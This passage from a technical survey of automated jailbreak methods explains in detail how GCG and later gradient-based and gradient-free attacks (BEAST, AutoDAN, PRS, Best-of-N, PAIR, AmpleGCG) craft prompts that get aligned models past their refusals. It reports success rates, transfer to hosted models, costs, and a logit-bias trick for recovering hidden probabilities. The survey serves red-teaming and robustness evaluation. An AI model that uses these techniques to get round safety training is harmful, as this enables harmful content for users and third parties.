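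*ECHO* reports its highest headline success rate, 89.23 per cent, on Qwen2.5-7B, where a request counts as broken if any of 25 saved prompts works. With one prompt per request, the rate is 71.92 per cent. Two people marked 200 of the single-prompt replies without seeing the automatic scores, and put success at 70.5 and 72.5 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent from HarmBench's automatic scoring. The search needed an average of 877 queries per request. Saved prompts worked on only 10 per cent of requests when Wu and colleagues tried them on GPT-5.4.

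### Eight changes to one recipe

Papers that propose a new objective often change the search method or the prompt as well. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore fixed a base recipe and applied eight published changes to it, one at a time. The recipe uses MAC, a GCG variant that did well in their ranking of optimisers, to optimise a 20-token suffix against Gemma-3-12B with the token-forcing loss. Each version produced 45 suffixes, from 15 harmful requests with three random starts each. They appended every suffix to 100 other requests and averaged the StrongREJECT scores, so the results measure how well a suffix transfers to requests it was not optimised for.

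| Change | What it does | Median score against the base recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | Uses a margin of 5 and counts the first token five times | Slightly lower |
| Clamped loss | Ignores target tokens that already exceed 60 per cent probability | Lower |
| Attention term | Rewards attention to the suffix | Slightly lower |
| Refusal-direction term | Penalises activations associated with refusing | Slightly higher |
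| Jailbroken target | Takes the first 20 tokens of a jailbroken copy's reply as the target | Over 1.5 times |
| Jailbroken teacher | Matches the copy's token probabilities over such a reply | Over 1.5 times |
| Warm start | Begins the search from a handwritten plea to comply | Over 2 times, with widely varying runs |
| Handcrafted layout | Places request and suffix inside a long handwritten prompt | Highest; every suffix above 60 per cent |

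The jailbroken copy is the same model with its refusal direction removed, so its replies are both harmful and in the model's own style. Its success supports the claim in *AdvPrefix* that the usual target hinders the attack. The four changes to the loss brought no consistent gain, but none of them scored whole replies, so this result is not evidence against REINFORCE or *ECHO*.

Some of these results depend on how many requests each suffix is optimised on. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised each suffix on ten requests, the clamped loss and the attention term rose to about 1.5 times the base median, and the jailbroken targets to about 2.9 times. Combining changes brought no large improvement. Adding the attention term to the jailbroken target or to the layout helped suffixes optimised on one request but hurt those optimised on ten.

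The layout's high score is little evidence of what optimisation contributes. As a control, the researchers used a fixed suffix of twenty exclamation marks, which scored 2 per cent when appended to the plain request and 72 per cent inside the layout. Optimising the suffix on one request raised the layout's score by at most about six points, and two of the versions optimised on ten requests did worse than the exclamation marks. When a paper reports a high success rate for a search that uses such a layout, comparing it with the score of the same layout and an unoptimised suffix shows how much the search added.

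## Searching over tokens with gradients

Once an attacker has chosen a loss, they need to find tokens that lower it. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 65,000, there are 1.3 million possible single-token swaps, far too many to run the model on all of them at every step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the best.

### One step of GCG

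The search starts from a placeholder suffix, often twenty exclamation marks. Let $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$ be the suffix's tokens, $x_i$ the one-hot vector at position $i$, and $L$ the token-forcing loss. Each step has four stages.

1. *Gradient.* One forward and one backward pass give a slope $G_{i,v} = \partial L / \partial x_{i,v}$ for every position $i$ and vocabulary entry $v$. The estimated change in loss from replacing $s_i$ with $v$ is $G_{i,v} - G_{i,s_i}$.
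2. *Shortlist.* At each position, the program keeps the $k$ tokens with the lowest estimated change. The slope of the current token is the same for all its replacements, so sorting by $G_{i,v}$ is enough.
3. *Sample.* The program creates $B$ candidates. For each one it copies the suffix, picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. *Evaluation.* It runs the model on every candidate and adopts the one with the lowest true loss:

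$$s \leftarrow \arg\min_{s^{(b)},\; b = 1, \dots, B} L\bigl(s^{(b)}\bigr).$$

Zou and colleagues used $\ell = 20$, $k = 256$ and $B = 512$, and repeated the step 500 times. The shortlists together hold 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that finding one suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat with these settings took 85 minutes on an older data-centre graphics card.

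As an example with invented numbers, suppose the request is "Name a fruit", the suffix has three tokens and the target is "Sure, here is a fruit". The current loss is 2.30, so the target has a probability of about 10 per cent. The sample contains three candidates.

| Swap | Position | Slope, current token | Slope, new token | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.00 | 2.26 |
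| B | 3 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.10 | 2.41 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.60 | 1.72 |

For swap B the estimate is 2.30 + (−0.8 − 0.4) = 1.10. A program that relied only on the slopes would choose B and end with a higher loss than it started with. GCG runs the model on all three swaps, finds that C gives the lowest loss, and raises the target's probability to about 18 per cent. It then computes a new gradient, because the old slopes applied only to the old suffix.

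GCG would still have adopted B if it had been the only candidate in the sample, because Zou and colleagues' pseudocode does not include the current suffix among the candidates. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, so an implementation should store the best suffix it has seen and return that instead of the last one.

### What GCG changed

HotFlip used only gradients to estimate the gain from each change, without running the classifier on each alternative. To find several changes that work together, it used beam search, extending a few sets of changes in parallel and adding up the estimated gains in each set.

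Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for triggers, which are token sequences that work on any input. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding a trigger reduced the model's accuracy from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. The triggers also worked on models other than those used to find them.

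AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues' variant of this search, tries replacements at only one position per step, so the step is wasted if that position has no good replacement. GCG spreads its candidates over all positions, so it can find a better swap elsewhere.

How much GCG improves on AutoPrompt depends on the test. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues obtained an exact target string in 57 per cent of cases with GCG and 3 per cent with AutoPrompt. When they counted any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request, GCG succeeded in 56 per cent of cases and AutoPrompt in 45. On Vicuna-7B, the rates for the same measure were 99 and 95 per cent. GCG's main advantage in these tests was in forcing particular words, and AutoPrompt was already a strong attack on the weakly defended Vicuna-7B.

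### One suffix for many requests and models

To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over several requests $r_j$ and, if the suffix should also transfer, over several models $m$:

$$\min_s \sum_m \sum_j L_m(r_j, s).$$

The search sums the gradients across requests and models to make the shortlists, then uses the summed losses to make the final choice. Zou and colleagues first limit the length of each gradient so that one request cannot dominate the sum. They also begin with a single request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for all of them from the start. The models must share a tokenizer, because otherwise the same vocabulary entry would mean different tokens in different models and their gradients could not be meaningfully added. The search also takes more computation, since it runs every candidate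 on every request and every model.

A single suffix that GCG optimised on 25 requests worked on 88 per cent of them on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and on 84 per cent of 100 new requests. When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded only 56 per cent of the time. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that this is odd, because a suffix that works on many requests is also a solution for each of them, so the individual searches should do at least as well. The 56 per cent therefore reflects a weak search, and many of the requests it failed on did have a working suffix.

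The success rate of universal suffixes also varies greatly from run to run. Li and colleagues ran GCG ten times on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each time optimising on 10 requests and testing on 510 others. Their search needed less compute, with only 20 candidates per step. The average success rate was 26.68 per cent, but individual runs ranged from 0.40 to 55.80 per cent, so an evaluator who saw only the worst run could have concluded that the model was almost immune.

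### Transfer in 2023 and since

GCG became famous for its results on commercial models, using suffixes optimised on open ones. Zou and colleagues tested 388 new requests on the hosted models of the time. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix, optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
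| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four attempts per request. Each prompt also had eight chances to succeed against PaLM 2, because the model's replies varied and one harmful reply among eight counted as a success. The researchers suggest that prompts transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna, the source model, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it unusually similar to them.

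More optimisation did not always improve transfer. In a run on four source models, the loss fell steeply during the first half and then flattened. Transfer to the commercial models improved in the first half but declined in the second, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to its source models. Suffixes from earlier in the run are therefore worth saving for transfer.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024) reports that a suffix optimised on only one request and one model can be universal and transferable. Two studies from 2026 show how much this depends on the target. *Breadth Beats Depth* optimised universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 20 requests from HarmBench. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) used the same model but optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests. The rates below are percentages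 for ordinary GCG with the tokens placed after the request.

| Target | Universal suffix | Separate suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 79.0 | 44 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 24 |
| Qwen2-7B / Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2 | 4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 49.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | 20 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite | 44.8 | – |

(*Breadth Beats Depth* gives both names for the Gemini model.) The universal suffixes transferred better, probably in part because a suffix that has to work on many requests can't depend on the details of one. But the studies also used different requests, judges and, for Qwen, model versions. In *Beyond Suffixes*, suffixes from the other four models worked on Llama-2 at most 1 per cent of the time.

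A transfer rate should also be compared with the rate without the suffix. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. By that measure, Mistral-7B complied with 42.5 per cent of plain requests and 46.0 per cent of requests with a GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna, so nearly all of the apparent transfer would have happened without an attack. A suffix optimised on Mistral made a clearer difference on Vicuna, raising the rate from 3.0 to 11.3 per cent.

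None of these studies tested a 2026 flagship model. The nearest evidence comes from *ECHO*, whose saved prompts rarely worked on GPT-5.4, but *ECHO* edits words without gradients. The high transfer rates of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how well a GCG suffix would work on a current hosted model.

### How later versions alter the search

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the GCG step, but they tested their versions on different models and with different settings, as Ben-Tov and Sharif note. The reported gains therefore show that a change can help, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

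**The gradient.** The gradient may change considerably from one step to the next, or from one request to another. Zhang and Wei smooth it with *momentum*, a running average that is standard in training neural networks. Their method, MAC, updates

$$\bar{G} \leftarrow \mu \bar{G} + (1 - \mu)\, G$$

and takes the shortlist from $\bar{G}$. With $\mu = 0$ this is ordinary GCG. For separate suffixes on Vicuna-7B the best setting raised success only from 75.0 to 76.6 per cent. The gain was larger for universal suffixes, where MAC processes one request at a time and the average carries information from one to the next. At $\mu = 0.6$ the mean rate rose from 38.1 to 48.6 per cent. But these are means of five runs, and the runs with momentum had a standard deviation of 15 points. Sitawarin and colleagues tried momentum in their own version of GCG and found no benefit.

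Li and colleagues change how the gradient travels back through the network. Each block of a language model adds something to its input, so that $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$, where $R_m$ is an attention or feed-forward module. The gradient therefore has one part that skips the module and one that passes through it. The researchers found that in most blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat the two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, and that the skipping part mattered far more for the loss. They therefore halved the part that passes through the module in every block, which raised the attack's success rate from 38 to 62 per cent. Weakening the skipping part instead reduced the rate to zero.

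A second change brought the success rate to 68 per cent. At one token in a middle layer, the program replaces the gradient with the difference between the model's internal state under the starting suffix and its state under the current one. The direction of progress so far then helps guide the next swap. The search needs fewer candidates when the shortlists are better. These runs tested 20 per step and took 3 minutes, while GCG with its original settings took 85 minutes and reached 44 per cent. On Mistral-7B the main benefit was speed, since the original GCG already succeeded 92 per cent of the time and the new version 93.

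Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, leave out the backward pass. They first record pairs of internal states $h$ and true gradients during GCG runs, then fit a linear formula, $\hat{G} = Ah + b$. During the attack the program computes $h$ and predicts the gradient from it. Because GCG still evaluates the candidates exactly, a bad prediction can spoil the shortlist but cannot make a poor candidate look good. On requests from HarmBench, success on Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9 per cent with predicted gradients and 49.4 with real ones. Where the attacks succeeded at all, the method produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. (The paper's headline gain of 532 per cent is for a one-step attack on embeddings, not for GCG.)

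That speed-up probably doesn't apply to GCG's usual settings. With 512 candidates per step, running the candidates takes nearly all the time, so removing one backward pass would save very little. The runs in this study lasted roughly ten seconds per request, so they must have been much smaller. The formula also must be refitted for each model and type of request, and the throughput figures don't include that time.

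GCG++, an improved version of GCG by Sitawarin and colleagues, uses a margin loss, filters candidate suffixes and skips those it has already tried. It also adds a space token to the start of the target string for Llama-2, which nearly always begins its replies with one. On that model, GCG++ produced the exact target in 80 per cent of cases after 500 steps, compared with 56 per cent for GCG. Adding the space token alone raised GCG to 76 per cent, so that change accounted for most of the gain. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ reached 94 per cent, while GCG remained at 56.

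The same team then replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens, and the attack still reached 78 per cent after 1,000 steps. Exact evaluation and a well-chosen target can therefore account for much of the result, while the gradient helps moderately.

Their other attack, PAL, is meant for a target whose weights the attacker doesn't have. An open model, Vicuna-7B, supplies the gradient and ranks 128 candidates. PAL then sends the best 32 to the target and uses the target's token probabilities to choose one. With at most 25,000 queries per request, PAL succeeded on 48 per cent of requests on Llama-2-7B by human judgement. RAL, the same attack with random candidates and no second model, succeeded on 26 per cent. On a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, PAL reached 74 per cent when the researchers also trained Vicuna on the target's replies during the attack. PAL needs token probabilities,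 which are mostly unavailable from newer hosted models.

GCG usually places its tokens after the request, but the algorithm allows other positions. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised them as a prefix instead, the attack success rate rose from 45 to 60 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94 to 71 per cent on Mistral-7B, so neither position is best for every model.

They also moved finished tokens from one end of the request to the other and counted an attack as successful if either position worked. For prefixes on Vicuna-7B, this raised the success rate from 83 to 99 per cent. The effect on transfer could be larger: suffixes from Llama-2 worked on Vicuna 24 per cent of the time in their original position and 73 per cent when either position counted. Some of the increase comes from giving the attacker two attempts, but once an evaluator has run the search, the second attempt takes almost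 no extra compute.

**The breadth of the search.** GCG follows a single suffix for 500 steps, and an early choice can leave it stuck. BOSS, the method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, divides the same number of steps among several attempts. It makes ten runs of 30 steps, selects four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps.

BOSS also changes how the program chooses among universal suffixes. Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 on four requests, while another has a loss of 1.0 on each. Both average 1.0, but the first fails badly on one request. BOSS therefore combines the average with the mean loss on the hardest requests. It considers a suffix only if it brings nearly as many requests below a fixed loss as the best suffix does.

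On Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent, and average transfer to seven other models from 52.5 to 69.7 per cent. The selection rule accounts for a good part of the gain. When the program used the rule only to choose the final suffix, and the plain average to decide which runs to continue, success on Llama-2 was 65.2 per cent. BOSS also improved other GCG variants, including I-GCG, a method by Jia and colleagues that varies the target's wording, can change several tokens at once and starts from suffixes found on easy requests. BOSS raised I-GCG's success on the source model from 29.8 to 66.8 per cent.

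The table puts each change's reported gain next to the conditions of its test.

| Change | Source | Test | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Zhang and Wei | Vicuna-7B, universal suffix, refusal phrases | 38.1 | 48.6 |
| Gradient flow, both changes | Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 20 candidates, HarmBench judge | 38 | 68 |
| Predicted gradient | Ciosek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, short runs | 49.4 | 50.9, about twice as fast |
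| GCG++ | Sitawarin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, exact target, 500 steps | 56 | 80 |
| Second model as guide and filter | Sitawarin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B without its weights, human judges | 26 | 48 |
| Prefix instead of suffix | Eddoubi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 as judge | 45 | 60 |
| Breadth | *Breadth Beats Depth* | Llama-2-7B, universal suffix, HarmBench judge | 43.7 | 78.7 |

Even unmodified GCG gives very different results in these papers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it scored 17.2 per cent in Ciosek et al., 38 in Li et al., 40 in Eddoubi et al. and 56 in Sitawarin et al. This spread is larger than most of the gains in the table. A new method may beat GCG's published score only because its test was easier, so the comparison has to include a GCG run under the same conditions.

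### Recognising a failed search

A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the search went wrong, and the record of the run often shows which.

If the loss stops falling while it is still high, the losses of the individual target tokens may show why. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked these losses during GCG runs in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* and identified the first token as the main difficulty. The usual loss weights every target token equally, so GCG can select a swap that makes the later tokens slightly more likely instead of one that makes progress on the first.

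Their remedy is to search in two stages. The first finds a suffix that makes the model begin with a word such as "Sure", and the second starts from that suffix to find one that produces the whole target. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised GCG's success rate on new requests to Llama-2 from 19.5 to 39.0 per cent. The first stage can also use another model. Starting from a suffix found on Mistral gave a success rate of 28.9 per cent, so a suffix that doesn't transfer directly may still save work.

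A stall on the first token can also have a simpler cause. The target may be wrong, as it was with Llama-2's missing space. Comparing the target's first token with those of a few ordinary replies would reveal such a mismatch before the search begins. If the target is correct, several short runs with different random seeds can show whether the first run was just unlucky.

A different remedy is needed when the loss is low but the model refuses or gives a useless answer. Li and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the exact target on 87 of 100 requests, but the judge counted only 68 replies as harmful. In at least 19 cases, then, the search produced the target and the attack still failed. More steps won't help in those cases, and the evaluator should change the target or score whole replies. If the model refuses outright, the first target token may be unlikely even though the average loss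 is low, or the prompt, when typed as text, may split into different tokens from those the search optimized.

An attack can also succeed without producing the exact target string. Of PAL's 37 successful attacks on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, only 6 produced the target word for word. The others began with a small variation or went straight to the harmful content. An evaluator who checks only the loss or the target string would miss most of these successes and would have counted Llama-2's 19 failures as successes.

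A success rate near zero is an especially unreliable sign of robustness when the search was short. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues, ordinary GCG succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 5.0 per cent of requests from HarmBench and none from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The search lasted only about ten seconds per request, so these results are little evidence that the model would withstand a full run.

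## Searching over text without gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to test. An attack without gradients has to find candidates another way, and it still needs a signal of which candidate is best. The quality of that signal depends on whether the attacker can see the probability of a whole target string, the probability of a single token, or only the model's reply.

### With open weights

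An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, but searching without them takes less memory and needs no backward pass. The gradient-free method most similar to GCG is RAL, the version of Sitawarin and colleagues' PAL that uses random candidates and no second model. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of RAL, each step makes 32 candidates by swapping in random tokens, drops any token sequence that the tokenizer would not produce from text, runs the model on the rest and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

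Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of all possible swaps would lower the loss, and that 10 per cent of those on a gradient's shortlist would. A program that tests 32 random swaps per step finds at least one improvement in $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or 48 per cent, of its steps. With the shortlist, it does so in 97 per cent. With 512 swaps per step, both figures exceed 99 per cent, although the shortlist may still offer larger improvements. With or without the gradient, the program runs the model on every candidate before choosing one. This helps to explain why GCG++ lost only part of its success without the gradient, and why RAL ranked about level with GCG when Ben-Tov and Sharif gave both the same compute.

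Sitawarin and colleagues designed RAL for hosted models, and they found a way to run it through OpenAI's service. The service listed only the five most likely tokens, which often left out "Sure", but customers could add a constant to any token's logit. In another invented example, "I" has probability 0.80 and "Sure" is missing from the list. The program repeats the query with 5 added to the logit of "Sure", and the service returns 0.50 for "I" and 0.37 for "Sure". The ratio of "Sure" to "I" is now 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. Adding 5 multiplied that ratio by $e^5$, about 148, so the original ratio was 0.74 / 148 = 0.005, and the original probability of "Sure" was 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004. Reading an 18-token target this way can take 36 queries per candidate, so the program drops a candidate as soon as the model's reply departs from the target. OpenAI later closed this route. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned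 LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports that the added constant no longer affects the probabilities the service returns.

BEAST, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), uses beam search to build several suffixes in parallel. It draws each token from the target model's own next-token probabilities, so it needs the full list of probabilities at every position as well as the probability of the target string.

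1. The program gives the model the request without the marker that closes the user's message, so the model continues the message instead of answering it. It samples $k_1$ different next tokens, each of which starts a suffix.
2. For each suffix it samples $k_2$ further tokens, which makes $k_1 \times k_2$ longer suffixes.
3. It adds the closing marker to each one and computes the perplexity of the target string, $\exp(L/n)$, where $L$ is the token-forcing loss and $n$ the number of target tokens.
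4. It keeps the $k_1$ suffixes with the lowest perplexity and goes back to step 2 until they reach the planned length.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the request is "Name a fruit", the one-token target is "Rose", and $k_1 = k_2 = 2$. The program samples two first tokens, " and" and " from", then two continuations of each. Because the target is one token, its perplexity is 1 divided by its probability.

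| First token | Second token | Probability of second token | Probability of "Rose" | Perplexity | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " and" | " a" | 0.40 | 0.010 | 100 | No |
| " and" | " flower" | 0.05 | 0.200 | 5 | Yes |
| " from" | " the" | 0.35 | 0.005 | 200 | No |
| " from" | " my" | 0.10 | 0.020 | 50 | Yes |

A two-token search ends here with " and flower". A longer one would extend both of the kept suffixes.

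The suffix tends to be readable because the program samples likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. Its readability also depends on $k_2$. With a single sample after " and", the program would probably have drawn " a" and had nothing to compare it with. Fifteen samples would probably include " flower" and some stranger tokens, and the program would keep whichever helped the attack most. Sadasivan and colleagues set both parameters to the same value $k$. Raising $k$ makes the attack more successful but slower, and the suffix less readable. A 40-token suffix requires scoring 351 candidates at $k = 3$ and 8,775 at $k = 15$.

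These two settings gave success rates of 66 per cent in 10 seconds and 98 per cent in 2.65 minutes when tested in 2024 on Vicuna-7B with a single workstation graphics card. A prompt counted as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. With one minute per request, BEAST succeeded on 89 per cent of requests on Vicuna-7B but only 9 per cent on Llama-2-7B. A filter that rejected any prompt less predictable than the least predictable plain request cut the Vicuna figure to 70 per cent. Doubling the time to two minutes raised the unfiltered rate to 96 per cent but left the filtered rate at 70 per cent.

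BEAST can't go back and change an early token, and it stops when the suffix is full. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that beam searches reached a low loss quickly and then levelled off, in some cases after using less than a tenth of the available compute.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) searches over whole passages of text instead of suffixes. It starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt, uses a language model to rephrase that prompt into a population of variants, and improves the population with a genetic algorithm. A prompt's fitness $S$ is the log-probability of the target string, which is the negative of the token-forcing loss.

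In each round, the program keeps the fittest prompts unchanged, so the best score can't get worse. It picks parents for the remaining prompts with probability proportional to $e^S$, where $S$ is a prompt's fitness, so a prompt with fitness −1 is picked about 2.7 times as often as one with fitness −2. Some parents swap sentences, and the language model rephrases some of the offspring. The program also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages that with the word's previous score, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words. When the researchers recombined only sentences, the loss stopped falling, but it kept falling when they added the word step.

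AutoDAN works without gradients, and Sadasivan and colleagues call it a black-box attack, but its fitness score requires the probability of the whole target string. Sitawarin and colleagues object that Liu's team gave no method for computing this probability through a commercial service. The GPT-4 calls for rephrasing cost Sadasivan and colleagues $10.25 when they attacked 50 requests for two minutes each. The starting prompt may already work, so it needs the same control as a handwritten layout.

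### With the probability of one token

PRS, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses only the probability that the reply begins with a chosen token such as "Sure". The request is placed in a long, manually written template, followed by a 25-token suffix. At each step, the program replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if that probability rises. A run lasts up to 10,000 steps. The researchers allowed ten runs from different starting points, but one was usually enough.

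On OpenAI's models of the time, a list of the 20 most likely tokens was enough, because a prompt could usually get "Sure" onto the list. Noise in the probabilities was a bigger obstacle. They varied when the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, even with a fixed random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model samples) at zero, so a search that accepts every apparent improvement will sometimes keep a change that had no effect.

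The success of random search depends heavily on the starting suffix. On Llama-2-7B, the layout alone had a success rate of 0 per cent, compared with 100 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random search raised the Llama-2-7B rate to 50 per cent, and to 100 per cent when it started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which the researchers call *self-transfer*. These figures come from 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

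Most newer hosted models don't return token probabilities, so PRS can't search on them directly. An attacker can still search on one model and send the result to another, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with Anthropic's models in 2024. Prompts with suffixes found on GPT-4 worked on every test request with Claude 3 Sonnet but on none with Claude 3 Opus. Yet Claude 3 Opus complied with all the requests when the researchers used their layout and prefilled its reply, so the failed transfer was poor evidence of robustness.

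### With replies only

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) make a random variant of the request by scrambling letters, changing capitals and altering characters. They send it, have a judge assess the reply, and repeat until a reply counts as harmful or they have made $N$ attempts. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, so Best-of-N doesn't search in the sense that GCG does.

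If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.001$, that is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and nearly 100 per cent after 10,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of 159 HarmBench requests when the researchers sent each plain request once. With Best-of-N, it complied with 41 per cent within 100 attempts per request and 78 per cent within 10,000.

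Resending an unchanged request also produces varied replies, but after 500 attempts, altered text had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered text, depending on the model. The method works even at temperature zero, where nearly all the variation has to come from the prompt.

Successful prompts often fail when sent again. Hughes and colleagues resent theirs 100 times at the original temperature, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 15 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts also make judging errors more likely. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000, so the researchers checked every flagged reply by hand.

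Some requests are much harder than others, so the success rate over a whole test set climbs more gradually than the formula for a single $p$ suggests. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, though the predictions were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law and derives the curve from a log-normal spread of difficulty across requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling each request at its first success, so the attempts on each request were not a fixed number of independent trials. Evaluators who plan to extrapolate would do better to keep sampling after a success.

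PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), makes more use of each reply. A judge scores each attempt. After a failure, the program gives an attacker model its previous prompt, the reply and the score, and asks for a better prompt. Chao and colleagues report that this often succeeds within a few dozen queries, not counting the computation used by the attacker and the judge. Sitawarin and colleagues object that PAIR can find only prompts that its attacker model would write, while a real attacker can use any tokens. They also cite evidence that PAIR does about as well as simple paraphrasing.

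A better prompt can greatly reduce the number of samples an attack needs. Hughes and colleagues put 100 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples alone had a success rate of only 6.3 per cent. Combining them with Best-of-N reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74 per cent success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### Training a model to write suffixes

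*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) does the computationally intensive search in advance. It runs GCG on many requests, collects every candidate suffix GCG tries, and keeps the ones that work. It then trains a language model to generate such suffixes for a given request. For a new request, the generator writes a few hundred suffixes, and the attacker tries them on the target. The gradient-based search is needed only to create the training data.

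Saving every candidate suffix helps because the one with the lowest loss often doesn't work. In a pilot with 30 requests on Llama-2-7B, GCG's final suffix succeeded on 20 per cent of requests, while at least one saved candidate succeeded on 77 per cent.

The trained generator wrote 200 suffixes for a request in about 4 seconds, and for 99 of 100 test requests, at least one of them worked on Llama-2-7B. On average only about 11 of the 200 worked, so an attacker with a single attempt would do far worse. The number of attempts also explains most of the generator's advantage over GCG. A universal GCG run succeeded on 39 per cent of the same requests with its final suffix and on 94 per cent with 257 suffixes saved during the run, while the generator reached 99 per cent with 257 suffixes.

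GCG took 122 hours to attack the 100 test requests separately. At that rate, running it on the 445 requests from which Liao and Sun collected the generator's training data would take about 540 hours, not counting the time to test candidates. The generator therefore saves time only for someone who will use it on many requests or can download one that is already trained.

### Where the budget goes

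| Attack | What it reads from the target | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | All next-token probabilities | Scoring 8,775 suffixes at $k = 15$ |
| RAL | Probability of the target string | Scoring 32 suffixes per step |
| AutoDAN | Probability of the target string | Scoring a population each round, and rephrasing |
| PRS | Probability of one token | Scoring up to 10,000 changes per run |
| PAIR | Replies | A few dozen replies, with drafts and judgements |
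| Best-of-N | Replies | Up to 10,000 replies, with judgements |
| AmpleGCG | Replies | GCG runs in advance, then about 200 replies |

The first four use their budget to search for a prompt, while Best-of-N uses nearly all of its budget to sample replies. Attacks with equal counts can therefore require very different amounts of computation. Scoring a 100-token prompt against a 20-token target means processing 120 tokens. Generating a 500-token reply to the same prompt means processing 600, and the judge then has to read the reply. A service that limits the number of messages would still count each as one. Counting FLOPs accounts for the difference in computation. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared PRS, BEAST, AutoDAN and PAIR this way in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, and PRS did best.

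A prompt found by search can look weak or strong depending on how many replies the evaluator samples. If it draws a harmful reply 15 per cent of the time, it has about an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful reply in ten tries. A reported success rate should therefore include the number of replies sampled.

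## Relaxing tokens into continuous variables and rounding back

GCG and the gradient-free searches run the model on many real suffixes to find one small improvement. A hybrid attack instead relaxes the tokens into weights over the vocabulary, so one gradient step can adjust every position. It then has to round the weights back to real tokens.

The relaxation has uses beyond jailbreaks. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) applies it to recovering an unknown prompt from a model's outputs, starting with equal weights on every token.

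### Why rounding can undo the optimisation

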